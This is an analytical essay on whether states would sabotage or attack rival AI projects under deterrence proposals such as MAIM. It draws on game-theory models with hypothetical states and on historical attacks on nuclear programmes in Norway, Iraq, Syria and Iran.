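Varland could use the delay to negotiate. Suppose each year brings a 15% chance of a treaty that removes the danger, whether or not Ostria's project is frozen. The three-month delay is then worth 1.6 instead of 0.8, and the two-year delay 11 instead of 6.3. But sabotage may make a treaty less likely. If Ostria refuses to negotiate with a government that keeps attacking it, Varland loses the main benefit it hoped to gain from the delay.

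Varland could also use the time to catch up. If it is two months behind, a three-month freeze puts it a month ahead, which gives Ostria a reason to sabotage Varland's project.

A state that hopes to copy its rival's models has less to gain from sabotage, because halting the rival's progress also leaves no new models to copy. Theft may then be the better choice. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of the MAIM proposal argued that stealing a rival's AI is itself a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

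If each state sabotages the other, both projects slow down and neither may gain on the other. *Against racing to AGI* counts this slowdown as an advantage of mutual deterrence. It would help if the main danger were losing control of AI and the extra time went into making it safer. It would do little for a government that cared only about its position relative to its rival.

### When better sabotage makes things worse

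*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), an early version of an article Schram published in 2022, shows how a state that gets better at sabotage can end up worse off. In AI terms, Ostria first decides how much to invest in a technology that will make it stronger. Varland sees the investment and either accepts it, hassles Ostria or goes to war. If there is no war, the two states bargain over the prize.

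Ostria knows roughly how good Varland is at hassling because it has seen Varland's earlier operations. But Varland may have secret tools, or be more or less willing to use them than Ostria thinks, so Ostria doesn't know how much it can invest before Varland goes to war.

In one of Schram's numerical examples, there is an 80% chance that Varland is good at hassling and a 20% chance that it is bad. At first the difference in ability is small, and Ostria invests 0.625 on the model's scale, the most it can invest without risking war. Then Varland's abilities improve, especially if it was already good, and it becomes worthwhile for Ostria to raise its investment to 0.825. Varland will respond by hassling if it is good at it, but will go to war if it is bad.

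The chance of war has risen from zero to 20%. Varland has gained nothing from its new abilities. Its payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.40 if it is good at hassling, and stays at 0.40 if it is not. Schram calls this emboldening. Ostria takes the risk because it expects an attack it can tolerate.

Better hassling can also hurt Varland by making it more predictable. If Ostria can't tell how much Varland will tolerate, it may hold back. But if public improvements make Varland's secret abilities matter less, Ostria can judge the limit more precisely and invest right up to it. In another of Schram's examples, this lowers the payoff of a Varland that is good at hassling from 0.525 to 0.475, even though there is no war.

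Schram thinks emboldening helps explain why Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out of Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. The United States had bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days in 1998. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike and he had worried more about exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran.

The same thing could happen with AI if a government came to see cyberattacks as a normal part of doing research. It might then push ahead until its rival gave up on cyberattacks and used missiles. Schram's result does not always hold. A state that could wreck every project with almost no effort or risk might discourage its rivals from starting any. His model also assumes that everyone can see the investment, which is often untrue of AI.

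Other models suggest that limited attacks could reduce the number of mistaken wars. In Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There*, a declining state does not know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own. If the declining state can respond in small ways, it need not go to war, and a friendly rising state can prove its intentions by holding back. Schram and Yoder conclude that mistaken preventive wars should be less common than prominent arguments suggest. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* similarly finds that limited containment gives a rising state less reason to misrepresent its intentions.

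These findings count against the prediction of mistaken early attacks, but they apply to AI only if Varland can see that Ostria is holding back, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

### Would both states sabotage each other?

In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the AGI race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies grow faster if the two countries cooperate than if they sabotage each other, but each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

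The following invented payoffs produce this result. Suppose AI is worth 10 to each state. A sabotaged state loses 3 in growth and 3 in relative position, and the saboteur gains 3 in position. Carrying out sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1. If both states sabotage each other, the changes in position cancel out.

| | The rival refrains | The rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **You refrain** | 10 | 4 |
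| **You sabotage** | 12 | 6 |

Sabotage makes a state 2 units better off in either column, so both states do it and end up with 6 instead of 10.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, separates two motives in games like this. Greed is what a state gains by sabotaging a rival that cooperates, here 12 − 10. Fear is the loss a state avoids by sabotaging a rival that sabotages it, here 6 − 4. If both are positive, as they are in this table, a state does better by sabotaging, no matter what it expects its rival to do.

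The result is sensitive to the payoffs. Suppose an unprovoked attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 4 instead of 1, because other countries punish it, while hitting back still lowers it by 1. Attacking a peaceful rival now brings only 9, so greed no longer gives a state a reason to attack, but fear still does. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are both stable, and a state should refrain if it thinks its rival's chance of attacking is below one in three. If sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1 but does only a sixth as much damage, refraining is better whatever the rival does.

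Root's one-shot result therefore describes sabotage well when the sabotage requires few resources, is effective and is hard to punish. The result doesn't establish that sabotaging AI meets those conditions.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that might follow from AGI breakthroughs), and each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, a state that broke a truce would gain 2 in the first year and lose 4 in every later year if its rival retaliated forever. It should therefore keep the truce as long as it values next year's payoffs more than a third as much as this year's.

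A truce in AI would be harder to keep than this suggests. Covert sabotage may go unnoticed for years, so punishment may come late or never. A wonder weapon also makes a single successful betrayal much more valuable. If the first year's payoff from breaking the truce were 100 instead of 12, a state would have to value next year's payoff at about 96% of this year's to keep the truce. And if the weapon prevented retaliation, even a very patient state might break it.

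Preemptive strikes increase fear. In the version where unprovoked attacks carry a penalty of 4, suppose a state that is hit first gets a payoff of 0 instead of 4. A state should then refrain from attacking only if it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is below one in seven.

In the last version of his model, Root adds shared dangers that accumulate, including AI misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could make cooperation possible. A shared catastrophe had no such effect in Tan's model, because a state could not make it less likely by waiting. Cooperation seems to depend on whether governments believe their own restraint would reduce the danger.

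### What could make small attacks a bad idea?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would slow AI very much. Developers can increasingly spread their work over many sites, so an attacker may not be able to disrupt enough of it at once. *Refining MAIM* adds that developers who notice damage to a model in training can limit their losses by going back to an earlier version. In the earlier example, an operation that costs 0.5 has to delay Ostria by about 1.8 months to be worthwhile, so constant disruption isn't worthwhile if each operation causes only a week's delay.

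Short delays also make a poor threat. If Ostria hopes to gain 100 from dominance and uses the same discount rate, a three-month delay takes away little more than 1% of its expected gain, and even a two-year delay takes away less than 10%. David Abecassis therefore argues in *Refining MAIM* that a state hoping to deter its rival would have to threaten other things the rival values, which is much more likely to lead to war. He allows that a cautious government might still give up its project if it thought sabotage was likely to make it fail.

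Targets will also harden. Suppose each covert operation causes 10% less delay than the one before. If defeat means a loss of 100, only the first five operations are worth carrying out. Varland delays Ostria by about a year in total and then stops, so the disruption is not constant.

If defeat means a loss of 1,000, hardening leads Varland to a more dangerous choice, an open attack. Varland continues its covert operations for much longer, but after sixteen of them, which together delay Ostria by about two years, an open attack gives it more delay for the same money. A government that began with cheap, deniable operations may therefore end with an open attack, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed.

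The risk of retaliation also adds up. If a covert operation brings a benefit of 0.8 but takes 0.5 to carry out, its net benefit is only about 0.3. If war would mean a loss of 100, a one-in-three-hundred chance of war is enough to wipe out that benefit. A government that carried out four operations a year, each with a 1% chance of starting a war, would have about an 18% chance of starting one within five years. It might not notice, because each decision would look fairly safe.

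A cyberattack on AI could have very serious consequences. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Tan notes that in a nuclear standoff, unlike in the AGI race he describes, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Sabotage is like the standoff here, because a state that refrains from it avoids the risk of retaliation.

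Even without a war, attacks can make the rivalry worse. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone argues that in most cases the attacker created the greater danger it was trying to avoid, as its victims became more hostile and wanted revenge. His cases are wars, so they may exaggerate the effects of a cyberattack, especially if the attacker stays hidden. But Ostria will probably have a good idea who is responsible if only one country has much to gain.

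The dissertation *Tying The Adversary's Hands* uses research in social psychology to explain how low-level violence can provoke escalation that neither side wanted. Even slight damage could do this, because a government may respond to the insult as well as the loss.

In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) study limited actions that could start a war by accident. In one example, a state chooses between a mild action with a 5% risk of war and a harsh one that would win it more of the disputed prize but carries a 20% risk. The state takes the harsh action if its payoff from war would be −1, but the mild one if war would be worse for it, at −2.

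The pattern can reverse when limited actions also lower the payoff of the state that takes them. In the paper's second example, the state that is better prepared for war is also better at limited operations. The mild action lowers its payoff by 0.1, but would lower a less prepared state's by 0.45. The better-prepared state therefore takes the mild action, and the less prepared one takes the harsh action, which carries more risk. Ostria would be wrong to assume that a small attack comes from a timid rival or that a larger one comes from a rival ready for war.

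Ostria might also mistake a small attack for the start of a large one. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that Varland is about to attack everything Ostria has. Such an assault would certainly begin with damage to a data centre, but minor sabotage also causes such damage in 10% of months. When Ostria finds the damage, it should raise its estimate to about 34%. In the earlier game of mutual fear, any estimate above one in three justified attacking first.

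Constant sabotage would be less alarming than occasional sabotage. If minor damage happened in 90% of months, finding some would raise Ostria's estimate only to about 5.5%. The most dangerous pattern may be occasional sabotage, or a sudden increase after a quiet period. But if sabotage were routine, Ostria could overlook the start of a real assault.

An operation that China or the United States would ignore in a quiet year could look like preparation for an invasion during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make such a crisis more likely to end in war. A government that disrupted its rival every month would have to stop whenever relations became tense, or accept the risk that its next operation would be mistaken for invasion preparations.

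### Why had nobody seen it?

Abecassis ended his April 2025 essay by asking why there were no visible threats or acts of sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Anyone who expects constant disruption has to answer that question.

His exception is important. Schram originally defined hassling as destructive military action, but Kenkel and Schram use the word for anything costly and coercive that falls short of war, including sanctions. By that definition, American export controls on advanced chips have been a form of hassling for years. They are open, cause delay, and carry much less risk of retaliation than an attack. A government that can slow its rival by restricting exports has less need for sabotage.

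China has no equally powerful controls over the chips American developers use, so such controls don't explain its restraint. It may not have believed that American AI threatened it with ruin. If a government sees only a one-in-ten chance that crossing the threshold would bring a loss of 100, the three-month delay is worth about 0.08, far less than the covert operation costs. China would also have had less reason to attack if it expected to copy American models.

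Convention may also have held governments back. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world treats training an AI model as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. A government that attacked first would have to persuade other countries to reverse that view. Convention explains the absence of open attacks better than the absence of covert ones, which nobody has to justify.

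Covert sabotage may also have occurred without becoming public. Large AI projects suffer ordinary faults and delays, so an attack could be mistaken for one of these, and a victim that discovered an attack might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or pressure to retaliate. The lack of public cases is therefore much better evidence against open attacks than against the cheap, deniable operations in the first prediction.

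## What do past attacks on weapons programmes show?

Nuclear weapons programmes have a much longer public record of sabotage than AI projects do. Since 1942, governments have attacked several of these programmes, often after overestimating or underestimating how close the target was to a bomb, sometimes by years. In Iraq and Iran, covert attacks preceded open ones.

### Norwegian heavy water

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and during the Second World War many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb. German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that can help sustain a nuclear reaction, for a reactor that might one day produce plutonium. Their only large source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway.

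A British raid on the plant failed in November 1942, and about forty men died. In February 1943, a small team of Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water equipment and escaped, but the plant was producing again within months. American bombers attacked that November, killing more than twenty Norwegian civilians. The bombing did little damage to the heavy-water equipment but persuaded the Germans to stop production and move their remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing eighteen people, most of them Norwegians.

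Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. By mid-1942, its officials had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they continued the work as a fairly small research project. Its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allied investigators became confident that Germany was far from a bomb only in late 1944, when they reached Strasbourg and read German physicists' papers there.

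The shortage of heavy water slowed German reactor research, but a working reactor would have been only the first step towards a weapon. By early 1944, British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large bomb programme, but the attack on the ferry still went ahead. The decision is easy to defend because the Allies feared that a German bomb might mean defeat, and they risked little extra retaliation since they were already at war with Germany. A state considering sabotage in peacetime would risk much more.

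### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a declassified assessment from 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, fourteen months after the assessment, when the estimate's most probable date had been about five years away.

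According to an official CIA history, the same dates last appeared in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes a CIA paper that repeated the 1953 date after the test, three days before President Truman announced it on 23 September.

The analysts knew their evidence was poor and warned that long-range estimates of Soviet production were "at best educated guesswork". But such a warning is easy to forget once there is a date to plan around. Soviet security was very tight, and spies had taken designs from the Manhattan Project that saved Soviet scientists a great deal of time. CIA agents had also collected useful information about the production of calcium metal, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal, but the agency's analysts were preoccupied with Soviet intentions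 and failed to consider it.

Four years later, the Soviet Union surprised the United States again. It tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

If the United States had planned to strike two years before the most probable date, the strike would have come almost two years after the test. Even a strike at the earliest date officials thought possible would have come ten months after it. A government that takes a range of dates seriously can still act too late, because the range may be too narrow.

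Some Americans called for preventive war. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, did so in a speech in August 1950, and the Truman administration disowned his remarks. A military study in 1949 had concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, so an attack would probably have started a long war in Europe. Officials also rejected a surprise attack on moral grounds. Restraint may have been easier because they mistakenly thought they had years before the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

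The United States did not fight to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons. This counts a little against Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The Soviet bomb also turned out not to be decisive, since the United States remained a great power and could deter an attack.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed the reactor would enable Iraq to build nuclear weapons within a few years. He also thought he had only weeks to act, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. An election was three weeks away, and he reportedly doubted that his opponent would order the attack.

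Begin's deadline therefore depended on when an attack would become harder, and had little to do with when Iraq would have a bomb. For the same reason, a state might strike an AI project just before its owners move it somewhere safer.

Iraq was less of a danger than Begin believed. Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme. According to a summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the programme was drifting in 1981 and was not set up to produce weapons, and political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best". The reactor was also poorly designed for the purpose. If Iraq had used it to make plutonium illegally, Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel.

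Braut-Hegghammer finds that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

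Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor probably delayed an Iraqi bomb if Saddam would have sought one anyway, and brought it closer if he would not have pursued one seriously without the attack. Nobody can be sure which is right, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes it hard to treat the attack as a clear success. The programme that the attack set off stopped only with the 1991 war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

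Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 went better. It destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret near Deir ez-Zor, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which probably made it easier for Syria's government to do nothing.

President George W. Bush had declined to bomb the same reactor. American analysts were very confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no sign of the other facilities needed to make a bomb. The two governments had much the same evidence but disagreed about how much proof an attack required. Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb, so it was reasonable for Israel to require less proof.

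INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli study of the two attacks, also gives reasons for waiting. An attack can bring sanctions or a full-scale war, and a better option may turn up, as when Libya gave up its nuclear programme.

### The invasion of Iraq

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the clearest case of a mistaken preventive attack. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. They thought Iraq could build one within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad, but probably not before 2007 if it had to make its own. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not think the evidence showed that the programme had restarted.

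Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq's ability to do so had been decaying for more than a decade. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war.

Earlier mistakes help explain this one. After the attack on Osirak, other governments badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security, and Iraq is a good example. Inspectors who entered the country in 1991 found a much larger programme than the coalition had known about. Analysts who had missed so much became reluctant to accept that there was nothing left to find, and they read Iraq's evasions as proof that it was hiding something.

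Better information was available before the invasion. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. It could have waited for more inspections at little risk, since its own agencies thought Iraq was at least months away from a nuclear weapon.

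The Bush administration called its policy preemption, but by the usual definitions the 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002 argued that a grave enough threat could justify acting even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. A government facing an unknown AI threshold would reason in much the same way. This reasoning is sound only if the threat exists, and Iraq did not pose such a threat in 2003.

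### Iran: fifteen years of disruption

Iran's nuclear programme is the longest test of low-level disruption. Iran has always said the programme is peaceful. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA think it ran a warhead project and halted it in 2003, although Israel and some experts believe it secretly preserved important parts.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main site for enriching uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted it. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's programme ranged from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and had about 19,000 by 2013. Assassins also killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012.

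An agreement in 2015 probably achieved more than the sabotage had. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and stopped using about two-thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors could also check whether Iran was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

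The covert attacks then resumed. Saboteurs hit Natanz in July 2020 and April 2021, and between those attacks assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old warhead project. Iran blamed Israel. Within days of the April attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% suitable for weapons, and presented this as its response. It might have done so eventually anyway, but the sabotage gave it an occasion. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

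### How close was Iran in June 2025?

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Israel justified its attack by suggesting that Iran was fast approaching a point of no return. But Lillis and Cohen (2025) report in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* that American intelligence officials thought Iran was not trying to build a weapon and would need up to three years to produce one and deliver it to a target.

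President Trump sided with Israel and said that Iran was weeks from a bomb. Sherman (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, found that Iran was close to having bomb-grade uranium but that experts expected a launch-ready weapon to take from months to two years. Anonymous officials later said that, before the attacks, American agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months (Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*).

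| Who made the estimate | What Iran would have | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | A nuclear bomb | Weeks |
| US intelligence, in the Miami Herald | Enough bomb-grade uranium and a bomb | 3–6 months |
| Experts, in Sherman | A launch-ready bomb | Months to two years |
| US intelligence, in Lillis and Cohen | A bomb it could deliver to a target | Up to three years |

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as having a bomb. Enriching the uranium would have been quick, building a crude device would have taken longer, and fitting a warhead to a missile would have taken the longest. A leader could set the threshold at the first step to support attacking or at the last to support waiting.

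All these figures are also based on the assumption that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Tollast (2025), in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*, reports that the American agencies' annual assessment in March 2025 concluded that Iran had not. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, though he was probably under growing pressure to do so. The main danger was that he would change his mind, and nobody could predict when.

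Israel's best argument was that it could not safely wait for Khamenei to decide to build a bomb if Iran could then finish one before its enemies noticed and responded. But this was as true in May as in June, so it does not explain why Israel had to attack when it did. Israel had also issued similar warnings for decades. In 1992, Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of parliament, said that Iran would be able to build a bomb by itself within three to five years. He could reply that sabotage and diplomacy delayed Iran, which is hard to disprove.

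### What the strikes achieved

Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. Early American intelligence suggested a delay of only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Department intelligence report*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also suggested that Iran could recover within months (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*). The Pentagon later put the setback at about two years. American agencies eventually estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the attacks.

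That is a gain of about six months in the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it tried, which seems small for an open attack by two countries. But Iran does not seem to have tried. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that in October 2026, sixteen months after the strikes, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. The real delay may therefore be longer than estimated, either because the strikes frightened Iran or because it had not been rushing to build a bomb before them.

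The attackers also lost much of their ability to see what Iran was doing. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked that day and the visit never took place. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the strikes, inspectors knew the weight of Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but they have been unable to check it since.

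Iran has cited the threat of further attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). So although the strikes reduced Iran's capacity to build a bomb, they left its enemies less sure how close it was to building one.

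### The war of 2026

With that uncertainty unresolved, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. According to Time (2026), Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. On 3 March, Grossi had said that the IAEA had no evidence of Iran building a bomb. But he had also told the IAEA's board that, after more than eight months without access, the agency could not give assurances that Iran had not diverted its uranium (IAEA, 2026). Both of Grossi's statements were true, so a government could cite whichever one supported its position.

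American intelligence contradicted Trump. In written testimony to the Senate, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June, AFP reported in *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). She omitted that passage when she read her statement aloud.

If Gabbard's written testimony was right, the war with Iran was a second war over a danger that was not imminent. It is a less clear example than Iraq, though, because preventing a bomb was only one of Trump's aims, and American attacks concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. After two months of war, American agencies still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb.

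The nuclear results may be better than this estimate implies. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that destroying Iran's air defences had made it less able to protect a future rush for a bomb. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that killing scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. But Eric Brewer, who used to lead American assessments of Iran's programme, pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

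Iran retaliated by choking traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, killing American soldiers in Kuwait and striking data centres in the Gulf. A truce in April and an interim deal in June did not settle the nuclear question. Grossi, the UN's nuclear chief, expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran insisted on a final deal first, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

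By July the United States was bombing Iran again, and Trump was threatening to hit Pickaxe Mountain. Israel believes Iran has stored some of its uranium and advanced centrifuges at this underground site (Yeung, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*, 2026). American analysts concluded that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and that the two countries were stuck between peace and war (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). In early December, the United States was relying mainly on a naval blockade, and Iran was claiming that tankers had hit its mines (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*).

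### Did disruption replace open attack?

In Iran, sabotage probably postponed an open attack but did not prevent it. Israel prepared seriously to bomb Iran around 2012, and some American officials had hoped that Stuxnet would persuade Israel to hold off. The 2015 nuclear agreement then removed much of the urgency. It is hard to tell how much sabotage, diplomacy and Israel's fear of retaliation each contributed to the delay.

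After each round of sabotage, Iran had more advanced centrifuges or more highly enriched uranium, so small attacks achieved less over time. This is how hardening eventually leads a saboteur to attack openly. But an open attack had also become safer for Israel. In 2024, Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to retaliate, and destroyed many of Iran's air defences. Israel might have attacked openly much earlier if the risk had been as low then.

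Iraq's experience was similar, though much shorter. In 1979, saboteurs in France damaged parts for Iraq's Osirak reactor before they could be shipped, and the next year someone murdered an Egyptian scientist who worked on the project. Israel was suspected both times. The work continued, and Israel bombed the reactor in 1981. In Syria, as far as anyone knows, Israel went straight to an open attack. It had not found the reactor until construction was well advanced.

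Open attacks did not end smaller ones either. The Allies returned to covert sabotage in Norway after their bombing raid. In Iran, two wars have led to a blockade, occasional strikes and an American offer of up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. A government that sabotages a rival's AI should not assume that one large attack would make further attacks unnecessary.

### What carries over to AI?

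These errors are discouraging for anyone hoping to time an attack on an AI project, because nuclear programmes are much easier to judge. A bomb needs a known quantity of uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and other countries can detect the first test, as American aircraft did in 1949 when they picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet one. AI has no agreed threshold and no comparable material for inspectors to measure.

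AI data centres are easy to see, but a government watching a rival's site could still misjudge how close the project is to succeeding. In August 1964, American satellite photographs showed that China's nuclear test site was almost ready. Analysts nevertheless concluded that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, because they thought it lacked the plutonium. China tested a bomb in October, using uranium instead.

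Destroying a data centre could also leave the most important part of a project intact, as the strikes on Iran seem to have done with its uranium. A trained AI model fits on a few storage drives, and its owners can keep copies anywhere. They would still need chips to run or improve it, just as Iran would need centrifuges to enrich its uranium further. If chips were very hard to replace, destroying a data centre could cause a longer delay than the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants did.

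The loss of information might carry over to AI too. AI companies have no international inspectors to expel, but foreigners can learn about their work from the research they publish and the models they release or sell access to. After an attack, a government would have good reason to stop companies from sharing any of this. The attacker would then know less about the surviving projects at a time when their owners had more reason to hurry.

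Nuclear history may understate the incentive to sabotage a rival's AI project. For most countries, a bomb mainly offers protection from attack, whereas the fear about AI is that one state will gain lasting dominance. Governments that believed this would have more reason to strike than Israel had when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. They would also have less time to correct a mistake if AI progress was fast.

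### Cases that nobody remembers

Famous attacks are a biased sample of the decisions governments have faced. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* tries to correct for this by also looking at cases in which a government considered bombing a nuclear site but did not. He notes that such attacks are fairly rare.

Decisions not to attack have had mixed results. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but held back. China got its bomb, and less than eight years later President Nixon visited Beijing. The United States also planned a strike on North Korea's reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Holding back turned out much better with China than with North Korea, though a strike on North Korea could have started a war that killed enormous numbers of people.

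The record also exaggerates how often sabotage leads to war, because it would omit any covert campaign that worked and stayed secret. Mistakes are also easier to prove in some cases than in others. We know how wrong the United States was about Iraq because it occupied the country and could search it. If Israel was wrong about Iran in June 2025, the strikes may have buried or destroyed the proof.

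The main limit of these cases as a guide to AI is that Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked them. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and China before they had reliable arsenals, but chose not to. China and the United States can now destroy each other, and none of these cases shows how a government would weigh that risk when deciding whether to attack the other's AI projects.

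## What do war games and the attacks on data centres in 2026 show?

In war games about an AI race, players often choose to sabotage their rivals in secret, and those who fall behind sometimes attack openly. This gives some support to the prediction of constant disruption. It is weaker evidence about mistaken attacks, because in most of these games a powerful AI really is coming. The 2026 attacks show that a few drones can put a data centre out of action for months, but they were apparently meant to hurt an enemy in an ongoing war, not to slow its progress towards a decisive threshold.

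### Covert sabotage in simulated AI races

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies and a facilitator tells them the results of their decisions. Abecassis reports in *Refining MAIM* that in two such exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects kept advancing, but more slowly, and he describes the pattern as stable. He had not yet come across a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes could halt AI development, though he admits that his sample is limited.

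The simplest game in Root's paper also ends in mutual sabotage. If the sabotage slowed Ostria by a fifth, Ostria would gain four points a month instead of five, and would take seven and a half months instead of six to get from 70 to 100. If Varland slowed by the same proportion, Ostria would still reach 100 first.

The players' choices are better evidence than the results, because the people playing governments decided for themselves to use sabotage, but a facilitator or a set of rules determined how much damage it did. The continued progress in the games therefore depends partly on what the organisers believed sabotage could achieve.

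The AI Futures Project, which runs the AI 2027 exercise, drew on about 25 earlier exercises to write the scenario of the same name. In the scenario, China steals an advanced American model, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on China's leading project. Only the American response is sabotage, because the theft leaves the original model working. The cyberattacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a protected site. Players who have read the scenario will probably expect sabotage to be normal and to do little damage, so later exercises are not fully independent evidence.

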